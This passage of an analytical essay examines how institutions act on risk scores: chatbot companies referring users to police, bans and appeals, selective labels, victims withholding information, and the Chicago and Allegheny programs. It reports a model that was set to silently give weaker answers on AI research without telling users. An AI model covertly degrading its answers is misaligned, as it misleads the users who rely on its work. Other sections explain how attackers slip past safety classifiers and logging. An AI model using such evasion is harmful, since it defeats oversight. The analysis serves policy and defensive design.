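The farmer's lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies can change what a message means. A man who writes that he will kill his son might be answering a question in a story the model was helping to write. Sending both sides of the conversation would give the police better evidence with almost no downside, whatever the threshold for a referral.

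### A case the police could check

In a Florida case, police also received one side of the conversation, but they found other evidence. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on *USA Today*, a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026. His messages turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend and then kill himself. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the Palm Beach County sheriff. A deputy who read them saw repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

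Officers then visited the woman, who told them that the man was jealous and controlling, and that she had broken up with him by phone because she feared how he would react. He had kept contacting her from new numbers, and she had saved many of the messages. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. The court withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years of probation.

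No reviewer at OpenAI could have known about the texts on the woman's phone. Those texts made it far less likely that the man was writing fiction or joking, and they justified an arrest that his ChatGPT conversations alone might not have. Some doubt about the plan remained. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

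### Anthropic's referrals

News reports describe three referrals by Anthropic between August and November 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the first, drawing on *The San Francisco Standard*. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man told the newspaper he had been joking. As of September 4, police had not arrested or charged him.

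The second user, a woman in Florida, wrote on September 26 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages and human reviewers reported them to police, according to *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police* (Constantin, 2026). Deputies arrested her at home, and by September 30 she faced a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a diary.

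On November 24 a South Korean man in his 40s, annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters and to send explosives by courier. 环球时报's *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed his messages and user information to the FBI, and that the FBI contacted the Korean police, who traced him through his IP address. Officers searched his home on December 2 with a tactical unit standing by, and he said he had been joking. The police found nothing dangerous and closed the case, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

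The Florida arrest doesn't show that the woman would have attacked anyone, so these cases can't be scored simply as one success and two false alarms. The law she is charged under makes it a crime to send a written threat of a mass shooting. A conviction would show that she made such a threat, and a company that counted convictions as true positives would be measuring how well it finds threats. Finding people who would go on to commit violence is harder, and when an intervention succeeds, nobody learns what the person would have done. The Korean search comes close to establishing a false positive, at least about explosives.

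The delays are also hard to reconcile with a standard of imminent danger. Almost four days passed between the San Francisco threat and the call to the police, and eight between the Korean threat and the search. A man with a rifle and a plan could have acted in that time. Brinsa thinks Anthropic was right to report both American cases, but objects that the company doesn't publish who decides, how quickly or by what threshold. In its privacy policy, Anthropic says only that it may disclose data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property.

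Two of the three threats were against Anthropic. Threats against AI companies can be real, and *The San Francisco Standard* reported that security guards that August stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed. But when a threat is against a company's own staff, the company bears much of the harm from a miss and little of the harm from a false alarm, so it has a reason to report at a lower threshold than it would for a threat against a stranger. Three cases that happened to reach the news can't show whether it does, but a published standard could if it came with figures that separate threats against the company from threats against other people.

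### Bans, appeals and the missing error rate

A mistaken ban does less damage than a mistaken police search, but bans are far more common. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company overturned 42,000 bans. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, about 10.6% of appeals succeeded, and 0.37% of all bans were overturned.

None of these percentages is an error rate. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, 42,000 bans were mistakes. If the people who didn't appeal were as likely to be innocent as those who did, about 1.2 million were. The true number could be anywhere in that range, or above it, since some innocent users may have lost their appeals.

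People who know they broke the rules may be less likely to appeal, which would put the number of mistakes nearer the bottom of the range. But an innocent user might also switch to another chatbot instead of appealing. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, so we can infer almost nothing from it about bans for violence.

Comparing overturns from one half-year to the next doesn't solve the problem, because the figures can change even when Anthropic treats honest users the same. If Anthropic made the same decisions again but also banned 10 million spam accounts whose owners never appealed, the share of bans overturned would fall from 0.37% to 0.20%. An easier appeal form could double the number of overturns without any extra mistakes. To estimate the error rate, Anthropic would need someone to review a random sample of bans again,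 including ones that nobody appealed.

### Child abuse material, self-harm and notices to families

Reporting to the police is only one way to handle a flagged conversation. Other kinds of content are handled differently, and the law and the consequences of error vary between them.

| What the company finds | Who it tells | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to another person | Police, often through the FBI | Imminent and credible risk (OpenAI) |
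| Child sexual abuse material | National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | Legal duty to report it once found |
| Adult at risk of self-harm | The user, with details of crisis services | Signs of distress in the conversation |
| Teenager in acute distress | A parent with a linked account | Possible signs, confirmed by trained reviewers (OpenAI) |
| Teenager banned over violence | A parent with a linked account | The ban itself (OpenAI, since July 2026) |

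The child abuse route carries far more reports than the others. OpenAI sent 126,597 to the national center in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is hundreds of times the number of police referrals over violence it would make in six months at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic sent 15,079. It used hash matching for 12,614 of those (84%), comparing a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of known abuse images. A match is strong evidence that the user uploaded a known image, so the company can report it without guessing at the user's intentions.

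Another 2,018 of Anthropic's reports came from a classifier that looks for new images. This evidence is weaker. Google's software had also flagged new images when the company reported the San Francisco father who photographed his son for a doctor. A company could reasonably report both kinds of image but ban users immediately only for known ones, and suspend them for new ones until someone has checked where the picture came from. Anthropic's published figures don't show how many reports in either group were mistaken.

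For self-harm, the person in danger is also the person who would suffer from an unwanted police visit. According to APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), OpenAI may report threats to others to the police, but it doesn't report self-harm. ChatGPT instead shows local crisis services and encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust. Showing a phone number to someone who doesn't need it does almost no harm, so the threshold for showing it should be very low. This distinction is harder to apply to people like the man in Florida, who threatened to kill both his former girlfriend and himself. Treating him only as a suicide risk would have left her without protection.

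Telling a parent is a step between showing a phone number and calling the police. OpenAI may notify parents of possible acute distress if they have linked their account to their teenager's. They can't read the conversations and are given only what they need to keep the child safe. A correct alert lets an adult who lives with the child act at once, while a false one may cause the family brief awkwardness. The harm is much greater when the teenager's distress is about the parent, and a suicide risk score can't detect that.

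Notices to parents also have to arrive, because a parent who relies on an alert that never comes may be worse off than one who never expected it. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found the notices sometimes did not arrive. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that other promised protections failed in tests by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families.

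In April 2026 OpenAI was also planning to let adults choose a trusted contact, whom it could notify if they seemed to need support. This would avoid some of the problems with notifying parents, because users pick someone they feel safe with and agree to the message in advance. It would do little about a threat to someone else, since a man who plans to kill his former girlfriend is unlikely to choose a friend who would warn her.

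### Should companies report more people, or fewer?

The case for reporting more people rests on how much harm a missed attacker can do and how much the police can find out. In the earlier example, half of the people whom reviewers kept were planning violence. Suppose that one planner in ten would carry out an attack, and that a police visit would stop half of those attacks. Then 40 referrals would prevent one attack on average. Twenty of the visits would go to people who were planning nothing, and most people would accept that to prevent a killing.

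By the same arithmetic, it would take about 1,200 of the extra referrals made under the looser criteria to prevent one attack, because fewer than 2% of the people referred were planning violence. If the company skipped human review and reported everyone the classifier flagged, the figure would be about 2,000. That many visits could still be defensible if each attack killed eight people and each visit were a friendly conversation. But police who received thousands of weak reports would have less time for strong ones, and might then prevent fewer than half of the attacks.

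The right threshold for a referral depends partly on how the police respond. If a detective phones the person or checks for complaints about them, a company can refer on fairly weak evidence and let the police look for more. If the report brings a tactical unit, as in South Korea, the company is in effect helping to decide on a raid and should have much stronger evidence. The company can't control the response, particularly when a report passes through the FBI to police in another country, but it can at least describe how strong its evidence is and include the model's replies.

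Privacy is the other main argument for a high standard. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and if they fear being reported, they may hide distress that someone could have helped with. Therapists face a similar conflict. In *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which a patient told his therapist he intended to kill a woman and then did, California's highest court held that therapists can have a duty to protect the person a patient threatens. APPSO draws the comparison with chatbots, but a therapist knows the patient, can ask questions and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and its reviewers judge strangers from text, so they will make many more mistakes at the same standard of suspicion.

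### What the law requires

American law leaves most of these decisions to the companies. According to APPSO, the Stored Communications Act lets them disclose users' data voluntarily in an emergency, but neither requires them to report threats nor sets a standard for doing so. The police can also request data. Governments made 28 emergency requests to OpenAI in the first half of 2026, while the company made more than 200 referrals in the following quarter. OpenAI now seems to contact the police about urgent cases more often than they contact it.

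Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would go further. It would require chatbot services to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone, and to direct the user to human help, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about someone who may kill or seriously harm another person. Services would also have to be open about their reporting thresholds in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*.

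The bill sensibly treats interrupting a chat and calling the police as separate decisions, but it leaves the hardest question, where to set the police threshold, to the guidelines. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticizes the bill more generally for leaving dozens of important matters to later regulations. Waiting has some merit here, because a regulator can revise a guideline in response to new evidence more easily than Parliament can amend a statute. But members of Parliament are voting on a reporting system without knowing how many people it would report.

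Neilson's *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that a service can't interrupt every dangerous conversation without scrutinizing an enormous number of lawful ones. He expects users to avoid subjects such as terrorism or mental illness, and companies to err on the side of caution, to their users' detriment. ChatGPT's conversations already go through automated detection, so the bill would not introduce scanning there. His concern about caution is stronger, because penalties under the bill could reach 3% of a company's global revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. If the regulator punished missed reports but not needless ones, companies would have the same reason to over-report as American banks do when filing suspicious activity reports.

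A law could counter this by requiring companies to publish how many of their referrals the police found baseless, provided the police told them. A House of Commons committee began hearings on the bill in November, and in early December MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicted that members would amend it. OpenAI has promised its own safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo points out that it hasn't committed to including referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats it ends automatically.

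## How does acting on a shared score change people's behaviour and the data?

Acting on a score can prevent the outcomes that would show whether it was right. People also change their behavior once they know how a score can affect them, or someone they dislike. The calculations so far leave out both effects because they treat scores as fixed.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court that jails a man until his trial never learns whether he would have attacked his partner if released. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that when a bank blocks someone from opening an account, it can never confirm that the account would have been fraudulent. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get a recorded outcome, or label.

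Suppose 100 accused men have the same score, and 40 of them would assault their partners again if released. The judge hears things that aren't in the file and detains 60 of the men, including 36 of the 40 who would do so. Of the 40 men she releases, 4 commit a new assault. A year later, the county uses its records to estimate how dangerous men with this score are.

| Whom the county counts | New assaults | Men | Apparent risk |
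|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if all had gone home (unknown to the county) | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Only the men released | 4 | 40 | 10% |
| Everyone, with detained men recorded as harmless | 4 | 100 | 4% |

The 10% figure is right for the men this judge releases, but much too low for all 100. Suppose the county then considers GPS tags as an alternative to jail. With the costs used earlier, it should tag men whose risk is above 20%. If it relied on the 10% figure, it would send all 100 home untagged, and the 40 assaults would cost 160, whereas tagging everyone would have cost 60. The 4% figure would also mislead advocates who call whenever the risk is above 5%, and they would call none of the 100 women. Both thresholds are correct, but detention, the harshest of the three actions, has distorted the risk estimates compared with them.

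When an advocate phones a woman, any later assault can still be recorded, but the call can affect whether one happens. If these calls prevented half of the assaults on high-scoring women, the records would understate by half the risk to a high-scoring woman whom nobody calls.

Retraining a model only on accepted cases can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a single round of such retraining can take a model as far as possible from the one that full data would produce. Put in terms of loans, the paper's example has two groups of applicants, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%, and everybody would repay. The model has a single weight, which can favor the smaller group at the larger one's expense or treat both alike. A lender that starts by favoring the smaller group lends only to them, and they all repay.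 Retraining then pushes the weight to its limit, whereas training on full data would have set it to zero and everyone would have received a loan.

Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of cases it has too few of. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that this often fails here, even when the file contains everything the decision-makers knew. If a court detains every man with a certain combination of facts, no released man has that combination, so there is nobody to give extra weight to. In practice, judges also see things that the file leaves out, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, so a released man may differ from a detained man whose file looks identical.

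De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the consistent judgment of experts in place of the missing outcomes. This works if the experts are right, but it would turn any prejudice they share into training data. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses disagreement between judges. A man whom a strict judge detained might have gone home if a lenient judge had heard his case, so the lenient judge's records supply some of the outcomes missing from the strict judge's. But they can't supply outcomes for men whom every judge would detain, and mistakes about those men may matter most.

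Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fraud model at eBay on 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million blocked ones, though these training-set sizes don't show what share of payments eBay blocks. The blocked payments had no fraud labels, so a language model wrote code that rewarded or penalized the fraud model's decisions on them, based mainly on a newer risk score and the type of buyer. When set to catch 80% of fraud by value, the fraud model had a precision of 55%, compared with 50% for a similar model trained only on approved payments and 47% for eBay's existing score. Precision can be calculated only on labelled payments, so the test doesn't measure how many blocked buyers were honest. Qu and colleagues also warn that their method could carry over the old system's bias if that system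 blocked payments for reasons the newer score doesn't capture.

A company can measure the fraud rate among payments it would normally block by approving some of them. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes these payments as a control group, and *Challenging Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Tabular Transformers for Fraud Detection* (2024) reports that Booking.com tunes fraud models on data from one. On the bank's earlier figures, approving a $1,000 payment with a 20% chance of fraud costs $172 more than declining it. Approving 500 such payments would cost about $86,000 and let the bank measure their fraud rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. Many banks could afford that. A court can't reasonably release a random share of the men it considers most dangerous, so the data will probably stay worst for the decision that does the most harm.

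### People who say less

Information can also be lost before anyone scores the form. A victim may answer honestly if the only result is a call from an advocate, but hold back if the same answers could put her partner in jail or bring child protection workers to her home.

The best evidence comes from mandatory reporting laws, which require certain people, such as doctors or teachers, to tell the authorities about abuse. Under these laws, asking for help can trigger an official report, although no score is involved. Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, surveyed 2,462 survivors who were waiting to chat with an advocate at the National Domestic Violence Hotline. More than a third had at some point avoided asking someone for help because they feared that the person would have to report what they said. The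 survey missed anyone too frightened even to contact a hotline, but it may also have over-represented people who had been avoiding doctors and the police.

About 8% of those survivors had been through a report, and 63% of them said it had made things worse. But in a smaller Norwegian study, *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence* (Vølstad, Douglas and Vatnar, 2025), most of the 39 victims whose cases had been reported said they were better off overall. The paper also cites a review that found that victims generally support mandatory reporting laws, and that criticized several studies for emphasizing the minority who oppose them.

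Both results could be right about deterrence, because a report can help the victim it concerns while the prospect of one keeps other victims from coming forward. The Norwegian study recruited people through shelters, police and treatment services, so it couldn't reach anyone who had avoided all three. It describes a Kentucky study of 388 women and men from shelters, in which 64% said they would have been less likely to go to a doctor or nurse if they had known about mandatory reporting, and 39% said the same about a domestic violence program. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents had already sought help. Interviews give more direct evidence, though from far fewer people. For *It Would've Been So Beautiful…*, Shaw, Bailey and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people who had survived sexual assault as adolescents, and mandatory reporting had deterred 16 of them from seeking formal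 help.

Patients also hold back when they fear losing their freedom. In *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, one participant told her therapist about her thoughts but not how close she was to acting on them, because she feared being hospitalized. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a university counselor because she was studying away from home and didn't know the local reporting laws. Unclear rules can therefore keep people from speaking openly even when no one would have reported them.

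Even an institution that promised never to punish anyone would get incomplete answers, because people also stay silent for other reasons. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* covers two large online surveys that asked about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. Of the people who had faced at least one of these, 40% in one survey and 47% in the other had not told their clinician about at least one. More than 70% of those who withheld something gave embarrassment as a reason, making it the most common.

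The evidence is much thinner for chatbots. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of 300 American ChatGPT users rated chatbot conversations as sensitive, but nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. Most participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) took no steps to protect their privacy when a chatbot seemed empathetic. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), most participants were comfortable or neutral about using chatbots for reproductive health, but nine of the women interviewed feared government access to conversations about subjects such as abortion. Some participants in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) hid their sexual orientation or gender identity from chatbots, but because they were concerned about privacy and data security.

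None of these studies compares what people told a chatbot before and after they learned that the company might call the police. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* (Al-Sibai) reports that many users were angry when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might, but angry users don't necessarily write less. Others may not know enough to be cautious. DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products, surveyed both users and non-users and found that only 25% knew the government could subpoena AI chats (*Survey*, 2026). Fear of being reported could spread as cases like the Florida arrests become better known.

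Even a modest loss of candor would cause victim services to miss many more women at risk. In the county with 1,000 cases, advocates who call every woman scoring 0.05 or higher reach 110 of the 122 who will suffer a new assault. Suppose a third of those 110 learn that the judge will also see their answers, and reply so cautiously that their scores fall below 0.05. The advocates then miss 37 more victims. At a cost of 19 each, these misses add 703 to the cost of errors in support, more than doubling it. Giving the judge a separate threshold wouldn't help, because the women are reacting to who reads their answers.

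### What a visible flag gives away

People can learn about a score by watching what it triggers. A refusal shows that a request scored above the threshold. If a milder action, such as a fallback, has its own threshold on the same score, a user can estimate the score more precisely. Banks keep suspicious activity reports secret partly so that suspects don't learn that they have been flagged.

Anthropic also tried secrecy, originally weakening Fable 5's answers about frontier AI development without telling users. AI researchers objected within hours of the model's release on June 9, 2026, and within two days the company had switched to a visible fallback.

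Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for first choosing invisible safeguards. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", it said, and that takes time. It could aim invisible ones more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes. People who don't know that a classifier has flagged them have little reason to reword their requests, so the classifier can target a narrow range of requests. If they can see the flag, the classifier also has to catch reworded versions, which many innocent requests resemble.

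Making the limits visible therefore risked more false positives. An Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more of them while the company refined its classifiers, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, says the company put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner and would improve precision later.

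Critics objected for different reasons. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible limits on biology and cybersecurity, though they seemed oversensitive to him. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without his being told "categorically misaligned", and said he could no longer trust it in his own field. After the change, he credited Anthropic with acting quickly but thought it had not fully restored trust.

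Others objected to the restriction itself, which the change left in place. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried, which would increase its power. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, considers the restriction legitimate and only its concealment a serious mistake.

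Counting only false positives understates the harm of keeping a safeguard secret. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens the answers to 20 of a million harmless requests about machine learning, and each weak answer does 50 units of harm because the user relies on it. A visible safeguard has to be broader and wrongly flags 1,000 requests, but each mistake does only 2 units of harm, the figure used earlier for a needless fallback. These mistakes add up to 1,000 units of harm for the hidden safeguard and 2,000 for the visible one. But the hidden safeguard also leaves every other user wondering whether Anthropic has weakened their answer. If that doubt does an average of 0.001 units of harm per request, through time spent checking or work taken elsewhere, it adds about 1,000 units and removes the hidden safeguard's advantage.

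Secrecy also hides mistakes from the company that makes them. Users can't complain about a flag they don't know about, so few people outside Anthropic could have tested whether there were very few false positives, as it expected.

Hiding a safeguard may still sometimes be justified. Anthropic said the restriction was partly meant to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their AI chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). A well-funded state laboratory would have the patience to probe a visible safeguard, and missing its requests could do more harm than missing an ordinary competitor's. But most people who ask about training AI models don't work for such a laboratory, and secretly giving worse answers would affect them too. Silently recording requests for review reveals just as little to an attacker without making anyone's answer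 worse.

### False alarms on purpose

Someone who knows roughly what triggers a flag can also get another person flagged. In a 2019 lawsuit, YouTube accused a Nebraska man of filing false copyright complaints against video creators and demanding money from them. A complaint could get a video removed, but the threat was serious mainly because each complaint also counted as a strike toward closing the whole channel. The man settled and admitted sending dozens of false notices.

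Each extra action tied to a flag makes such an attack more harmful without requiring more work from the attacker. On the earlier figures, declining an honest $1,000 payment does $40 of harm. If the same alert also closes the account, the harm rises to $6,040. Someone with a grudge would have little interest in getting a payment declined, but might go to some trouble to cut a former partner off from her wages.

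A score's past accuracy doesn't protect it from attackers, because they choose which accounts to get flagged. Suppose 100 accounts a month reach the bank's threshold for closure and 80 of them belong to fraudsters, which just meets the 80% that closure requires. If someone sets off alerts that push another 100 accounts over the threshold, all of them honest, only 40% of the flagged accounts belong to fraudsters. The bank's software hasn't changed, so its test results on last year's payments would still look excellent.

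AI accounts have a similar weakness. Anthropic has seen attackers misuse stolen Claude accounts, and when a thief's request is flagged, the account's owner is the first to face the consequences. She may hardly notice a weaker answer, but after a ban or a police visit she has to prove that someone else wrote the messages, perhaps after losing access to the records that would show it.

### One evaded score

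Other attackers try to get a low score for a dangerous request. Suppose a company uses one classifier to decide whether to block a request, record it for review and ban the sender, and the classifier misses 10% of attacks. Those attacks are answered, go unrecorded and don't lead to bans. If recording used a second detector that also missed 10%, and its misses were independent of the first's, only 1% of attacks would escape both. Real detectors tend to share some weaknesses, so their misses overlap more than this. If the second missed half of the attacks that the first missed, 5% would escape both.

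Separate thresholds on the same score help only when evasion lowers the score below the higher threshold but not the lower one. Suppose the company blocks at 0.5 and records at 0.05. If an attack that would normally score 0.9 scores 0.1 instead, it gets past the block but still leaves a record. If it scores 0.01, it avoids both. The setting that Anthropic applied to its contractors turned off both blocking and recording, so it had the same effect without any evasion.

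Some protections use different evidence. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic lists live classifiers alongside controls on who can get an exemption, a bug bounty that pays people to find weaknesses, and threat intelligence (research into what attackers are doing). A person who gets past the classifier may still fail an identity check or be found by an investigation that started from other evidence.

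Evasion also leaves a gap in the data. An AI company that reviews only flagged conversations lacks outcomes for the people it left alone, unlike a court, which lacks them for the people it acted against. A month with few flags could mean that there were few attacks or that the classifier missed most of them, and a classifier retrained on reviewed flags won't learn from the attacks it missed. Reviewers could find some of those attacks by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, but attacks are so rare that reviewers would have to read a great many innocent people's messages to find each one.

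## When should a score be split, and how?

A second detector can catch what the first one misses, but someone has to build it, supply it with data and keep checking it. Other ways of splitting take much less work and are often just as effective. For example, an advocate and a judge can use the same form with different thresholds, so that the advocate calls at two yes answers and the judge considers jail only at six. An institution can use five tests to decide how much further to split its decisions.

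### Five tests

The most important test is whether the actions depend on the same outcome. For each action, someone should write down the event it is meant to prevent, then check how often that event occurred among people with the same score. If those people's risks differ widely, as they did between defendants who would miss court and those who would be violent, no threshold will help.

The score also has to be calibrated near every threshold in use. In the county with 1,000 cases, 25 of the 250 cases scored 0.10 led to a new assault. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 7% and 14%, which is above the advocates' threshold of 5%, so they are right to call. Of the 50 men who scored 0.90, 45 committed a new assault, so the true rate is probably between about 79% and 96%. The court's threshold is 80%, so the true rate even for the highest-scoring men could be slightly below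 it.

The next step is to count the cases between the thresholds. The county had 350 such cases, and sharing a threshold added 450 units of cost. If each of the two middle groups had contained only five people, sharing would have added 15 units, which might be too few to justify running two procedures.

Actions also differ in how reversible they are and how much proof they require. A higher threshold makes mistakes rarer, but it doesn't provide a reason specific to one person. One in ten men with a calibrated score of 0.9 would not commit a new assault, and the score doesn't identify them. A court that needs to know who they are has to find evidence that wasn't used in the score.

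Finally, one action may make the information that another needs less reliable, either because people hold back their answers or because the action hides what would have happened without it. A county can test whether victims are holding back by comparing their answers before and after judges begin to see them. About 360 interviews in each period would usually be enough to detect a drop from 40% to 30% in the share of women who report being choked. Police in Pima County completed nearly that many interviews a month.

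### Five remedies

These remedies run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

1. Give each action its own threshold. This is enough if the actions depend on the same outcome and the score is calibrated. Someone has to choose the cost ratios and train staff to use them.
2. Add a second review before the action that is harder to undo. As with the police reports above, this helps most if reviewers see evidence that the classifier didn't. The cost is staff time on every flagged case.
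3. Predict each outcome separately from the same data, as the Public Safety Assessment does. Each outcome then needs enough recorded cases and its own checks.
4. Build fully separate scores, with different data and different people allowed to see them. This protects information that people would withhold if it could be used against them, but the institution has to run two systems.
5. Take one action off the score altogether, and either offer it to everyone or decide it on other evidence. This gives up whatever the score could have added. For something as cheap as a text reminder, though, it may be the least expensive remedy of all.

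The table applies the tests to three pairs of actions from earlier examples.

| Test | Victim support and jail | Declined payment and closed account | Ban and police report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome? | Roughly: a new assault | No: a fraudulent payment, and a dishonest customer | No: broken rules, and future violence |
| Calibrated near each threshold? | At 0.05, yes; at 0.8, uncertain | The bank can check by approving some risky payments | Very hard to check, because attacks are so rare |
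| Cases between the thresholds | 350 of 1,000 | Payments with a 4% to 80% chance of fraud | Probably most users banned over violence |
| Harder to undo | Jail | Closure | Police report |
| Does one action spoil information? | Yes: victims may hold back | Yes: declined payments have no recorded outcome | Yes: a ban may hide later warnings |
| Remedy | Keep the victim's answers out of court | Separate thresholds, and evidence about the customer before closure | One flag to start a review, then a separate standard and more evidence for a report |

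The remedy for victim support and jail may be impossible where the defense can obtain the form, as it can in New Jersey. The county could then stop using the score for support and offer support to every victim. Advocates would miss nobody but would make 588 more unneeded offers, raising the weighted total of support errors from 518 to 878. Since each missed victim counts as much as 19 unneeded offers, the universal offer is better if more than about 19 of the 110 women whom advocates would otherwise reach would hide their danger on a form that a judge might read.

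### Chicago's list of victims and suspects

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people at high risk of gun violence. A model had estimated each person's risk of being murdered. It counted how many of the person's co-arrestees were later murdered, and how many later murder victims had been arrested with any of the co-arrestees. Police headquarters adjusted the list but gave commanders little guidance on how to use it.

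In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this pilot for RAND, a research organization. The police would not choose people at random, so the researchers drew a comparison group from 17,754 other people with arrest records and links to murder victims. They weighted this group to resemble the people on the list in age, race, arrest history and other respects, and adjusted for the remaining differences. They also studied the city's monthly homicides from 2004 to 2014.

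Being on the list did not detectably change a person's chance of being shot or killed in the following year. Homicides in the city were already falling when the list came out. They appeared to drop at that date, but they also appeared to drop when the researchers entered false start dates up to six months earlier.

People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate is shaky because it is based on nine people from the list and five from the matched group, and its standard error implies a range from about 1.2 to 6.7. It was also the only one of five outcomes to show a statistically significant difference. The police's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, they were using a prediction of who would be murdered to identify shooting suspects.

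Three of the 426 people (0.7%) were murdered within the year, 233 times the rate for an average Chicago resident. Offering help to 142 people to reach one who would otherwise be killed could easily be worthwhile, but the same figure gives no reason to prosecute the other 141 more harshly. Yet only one of the 22 police districts made formal visits with a representative of a nonprofit that coordinates services, so the study provides little evidence about whether outreach based on a score can save lives. Hollywood told a reporter that the problem was more how the police ran the program than the idea of prediction, according to Fortune (2016).

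Later versions of the model predicted whether someone would be either the victim or the offender in a shooting. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes how the police used the scores. They helped select people for a program that connected them with social services. They were also one of ten possible criteria for a tougher prosecution program, and part of the department's strategy against gangs. People contacted through the services program could face harsher charges if police arrested them again.

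399,412 people had a score by July 2018. The model scored only people who had been arrested, so a shooting victim with no arrests couldn't get help through it. All sworn officers could look up the scores, and nobody monitored how they used them. Several senior officers believed the score was only for the services program. The department ended the program in November 2019, and nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

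Separate thresholds could not have fixed this, because a man likely to be shot and a man likely to shoot someone could have the same score. The inspector general recommended that any future program consider whether a score indicates a likely victim or a likely shooter, and limit access to the scores to people who need them. Separate predictions might still not help much, since Saunders and colleagues note that victims and offenders overlap heavily and both scores would often pick out the same men, but limiting access would help even then.

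### Two scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, chose separate scores. When someone reports suspected child abuse, the county's Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives hotline staff a risk score for the family. The county can't use that score to guide help before anyone has made a report. According to the website freshspectrum, the county had never received a report about the family in half of the cases in which a child was seriously injured or killed. In September 2020 the county began piloting Hello Baby, which uses a different model to offer services to parents of newborns.

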